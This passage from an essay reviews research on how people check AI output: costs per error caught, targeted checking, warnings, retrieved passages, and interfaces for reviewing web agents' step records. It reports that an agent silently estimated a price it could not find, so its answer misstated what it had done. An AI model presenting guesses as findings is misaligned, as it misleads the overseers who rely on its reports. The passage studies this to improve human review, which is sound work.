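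The formula also helps to compare ways of checking. With the explanation, people took 25.4 seconds per answer and caught about 40% of errors. With the full article, they took 45.8 seconds and caught about 74%. The time spent per error caught is the time per answer divided by the share of errors caught and by the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, that comes to about 105 minutes with the explanation, 104 with the article and 68 with the passages. Checking with the explanation is therefore faster per answer than checking with the article, but no more efficient at finding errors. These comparisons are rough because the published times cover only the judgements that people got right.

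Readers can save time by checking only the sentences where an error could do serious harm. In a medical note, those are the sentences with doses and diagnoses, not the one about the weather on the way to the clinic. Checking just those five sentences takes an eighth of the time needed for the whole note and may avoid most of the harm, though it does not help with omissions. People already seem to reason somewhat like this, since 39% of those surveyed by Warren and colleagues said that an important or high-stakes subject leads them to double-check.

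Readers rarely know a model's error rate on their own documents, and the confidence ratings in the CSIRO experiment suggest that people are poor judges of what share of errors they catch. The person who spends time checking may also not be the one harmed by a missed error. A doctor who signs a note without reading it saves a few minutes, but the next doctor or the patient has to deal with any error in it.

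Courts have shifted some of that loss back. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing invented cases. This gives people more reason to check, but a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Invented cases are easy to expose, so either those lawyers underestimated the risk or the penalties seemed remote.

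### Making checks cheaper and more accurate

A general warning, the simplest aid, seems to do very little. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed the model's diagnostic advice. Such a notice applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

More specific information works better. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, which helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. For a model that writes trial summaries, the description might be that it often omits the number of patients who withdrew, so readers would know to check for that number.

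Highlighting the words a model is uncertain about has had mixed results. In a 2025 experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested such highlighting, a standing disclaimer, and advice that only implied its answer. All three led people to accept fewer wrong answers in at least some cases, but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. Making people more suspicious of everything helps little when most of what they read is correct.

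Retrieved passages have the best support so far. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool for extracting data from scientific papers. SCILIRE finds the three most relevant paragraphs using the same method as the CSIRO experiment and bolds the matching words. It also shows how closely the text in each table cell matches the paper. A weak match is a useful reason to check the cell, but a strong match is less reassuring because a sentence with one wrong digit still matches almost perfectly.

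The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. They preferred excerpts from a source to a bare link, and one said they would click on a source but probably not when in a rush. In the researchers' larger experiment, with 5,151 people, labels for sources and confidence had only small effects on how participants viewed an answer, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

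Making a check faster doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing the work of a program that carries out tasks on the web. The reviewers had a record of its steps and screenshots instead of a supplied document. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium for a family. In six of 12 attempts, the program could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of the people reviewing those attempts noticed.

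The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the record. Reviewers caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the program's steps, 52% with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the program's assumptions. This ranking is tentative, because only 12 people took part, each design was tested on different tasks, and the percentages represent nine, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart showed them a sensible plan but not the mistake made in carrying it out, while a list of assumptions could show that the program had guessed a price.

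Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a final interface around that list and tested it with another 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. People's satisfaction with a tool, or their confidence in using it, is therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them check.

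An organisation that relies on reviewers could measure their catch rate directly by planting realistic errors in some outputs, as Hassnain did with translated programs, and counting how many the reviewers find. It would have to remove the planted errors afterwards. The cost calculation requires this catch rate, and planting errors regularly would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when real ones have become rare.
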